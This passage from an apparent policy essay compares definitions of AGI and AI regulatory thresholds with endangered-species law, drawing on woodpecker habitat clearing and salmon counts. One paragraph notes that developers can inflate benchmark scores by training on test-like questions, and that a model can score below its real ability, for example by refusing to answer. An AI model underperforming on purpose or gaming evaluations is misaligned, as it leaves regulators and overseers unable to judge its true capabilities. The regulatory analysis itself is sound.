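Kaplow also separates whether a law is a rule from how simple it is. California's compute threshold is a simple rule, while the Red List's five criteria form a complicated one. Simple rules are more likely to misclassify cases, as California's does when a very capable model is trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators could add a second exact test, such as a score on a set of dangerous tasks, without resorting to phrases like "meaningful assistance". Complicated rules are harder to follow, but the few companies that build such models can afford lawyers to interpret them.

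### Where the comparison with species fails

Species law is only one possible comparison for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention privacy and fairness, whose meanings people dispute because they hold different values. Google DeepMind's researchers modelled their levels of AGI on the standard grades for self-driving cars. Species law has the advantage of a long record of costly decisions made under rival definitions, but that record is a poor guide in some respects.

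One difference is that "intelligence" is a term of praise, unlike "species". *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that any definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, whereas a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. Values also influence species lists, but mainly because of the consequences of listing a species.

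Biologists also agree on more than AGI researchers do. De Queiroz could treat the older species concepts as evidence of one process, the separation of lineages, because nearly everyone accepted that this process occurs. Researchers who define AGI by paid work, mental abilities or speed of learning do not agree on an underlying process. If the realists turn out to be right about intelligence, someone may be able to unify these definitions in the same way. Until then, the definitions are more likely to remain measures of different things.

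The most important difference for policy is that AI companies write their own thresholds and measure whether their systems meet them. A timber company may lobby Congress or sue the Fish and Wildlife Service, but it does not decide whether the woodpeckers on its land are endangered. The Service has biases too, as its 2013 wolf proposal suggests, but it does not profit from the species it classifies. Because the Service has less at stake than an AI company does, the lessons of wildlife law about vague wording apply better to the European Commission than to a voluntary framework.

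Companies can also change the thing they are measuring, whereas salmon do not behave differently because a biologist is counting them. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data. A model can also score below its real ability, for example by refusing to answer, which is why OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests.

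People can still change the count, however. Hatcheries added so many salmon to north-western rivers that the totals were a poor measure of the wild runs. Landowners have gone further and destroyed habitat before a protected species could settle there. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) examines the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. Once the birds settle on a property, the Act can restrict logging there, so the owner has a reason to cut the trees before they are old enough to attract any.

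Lueck and Michael examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, using data from 1984 to 1990. Owners whose plots were closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them at a younger age. The study was not an experiment, and land near woodpeckers may differ in other ways that also affect logging. But the pattern is what one would expect if owners were trying to avoid the law, and it is hard to explain otherwise.

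Landowners, like AI developers, react to a threshold before they reach it. A company that kept its training compute just below 10^26 operations to escape California's law would be doing something similar to a landowner who clears the pines. But the landowner then has no woodpeckers, so an inspector who finds none is correct, even though the owner has defeated the purpose of the law. The developer may still have a dangerous model, and regulators couldn't tell from the compute figure. AI thresholds therefore need more checking of whether the measurement still tracks the danger.

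The other practical difference is that AI changes faster. Wildlife agencies have taken 14 to 19 years to act on some petitions. Slow decisions can be fatal for a species, but most populations change over years or decades. Sarma and colleagues report that four AI companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025. The International AI Safety Report, an annual survey of the field, issued two extra updates that year to keep up.

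The court case over Oregon's coast coho lasted years. A similar case over an AI model would end long after the model had left the market. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring several indicators continuously, because yearly assessments would be too slow if AI's abilities change very quickly. California reviews its definition of a frontier model once a year, and the legislature must then pass a bill to change it.
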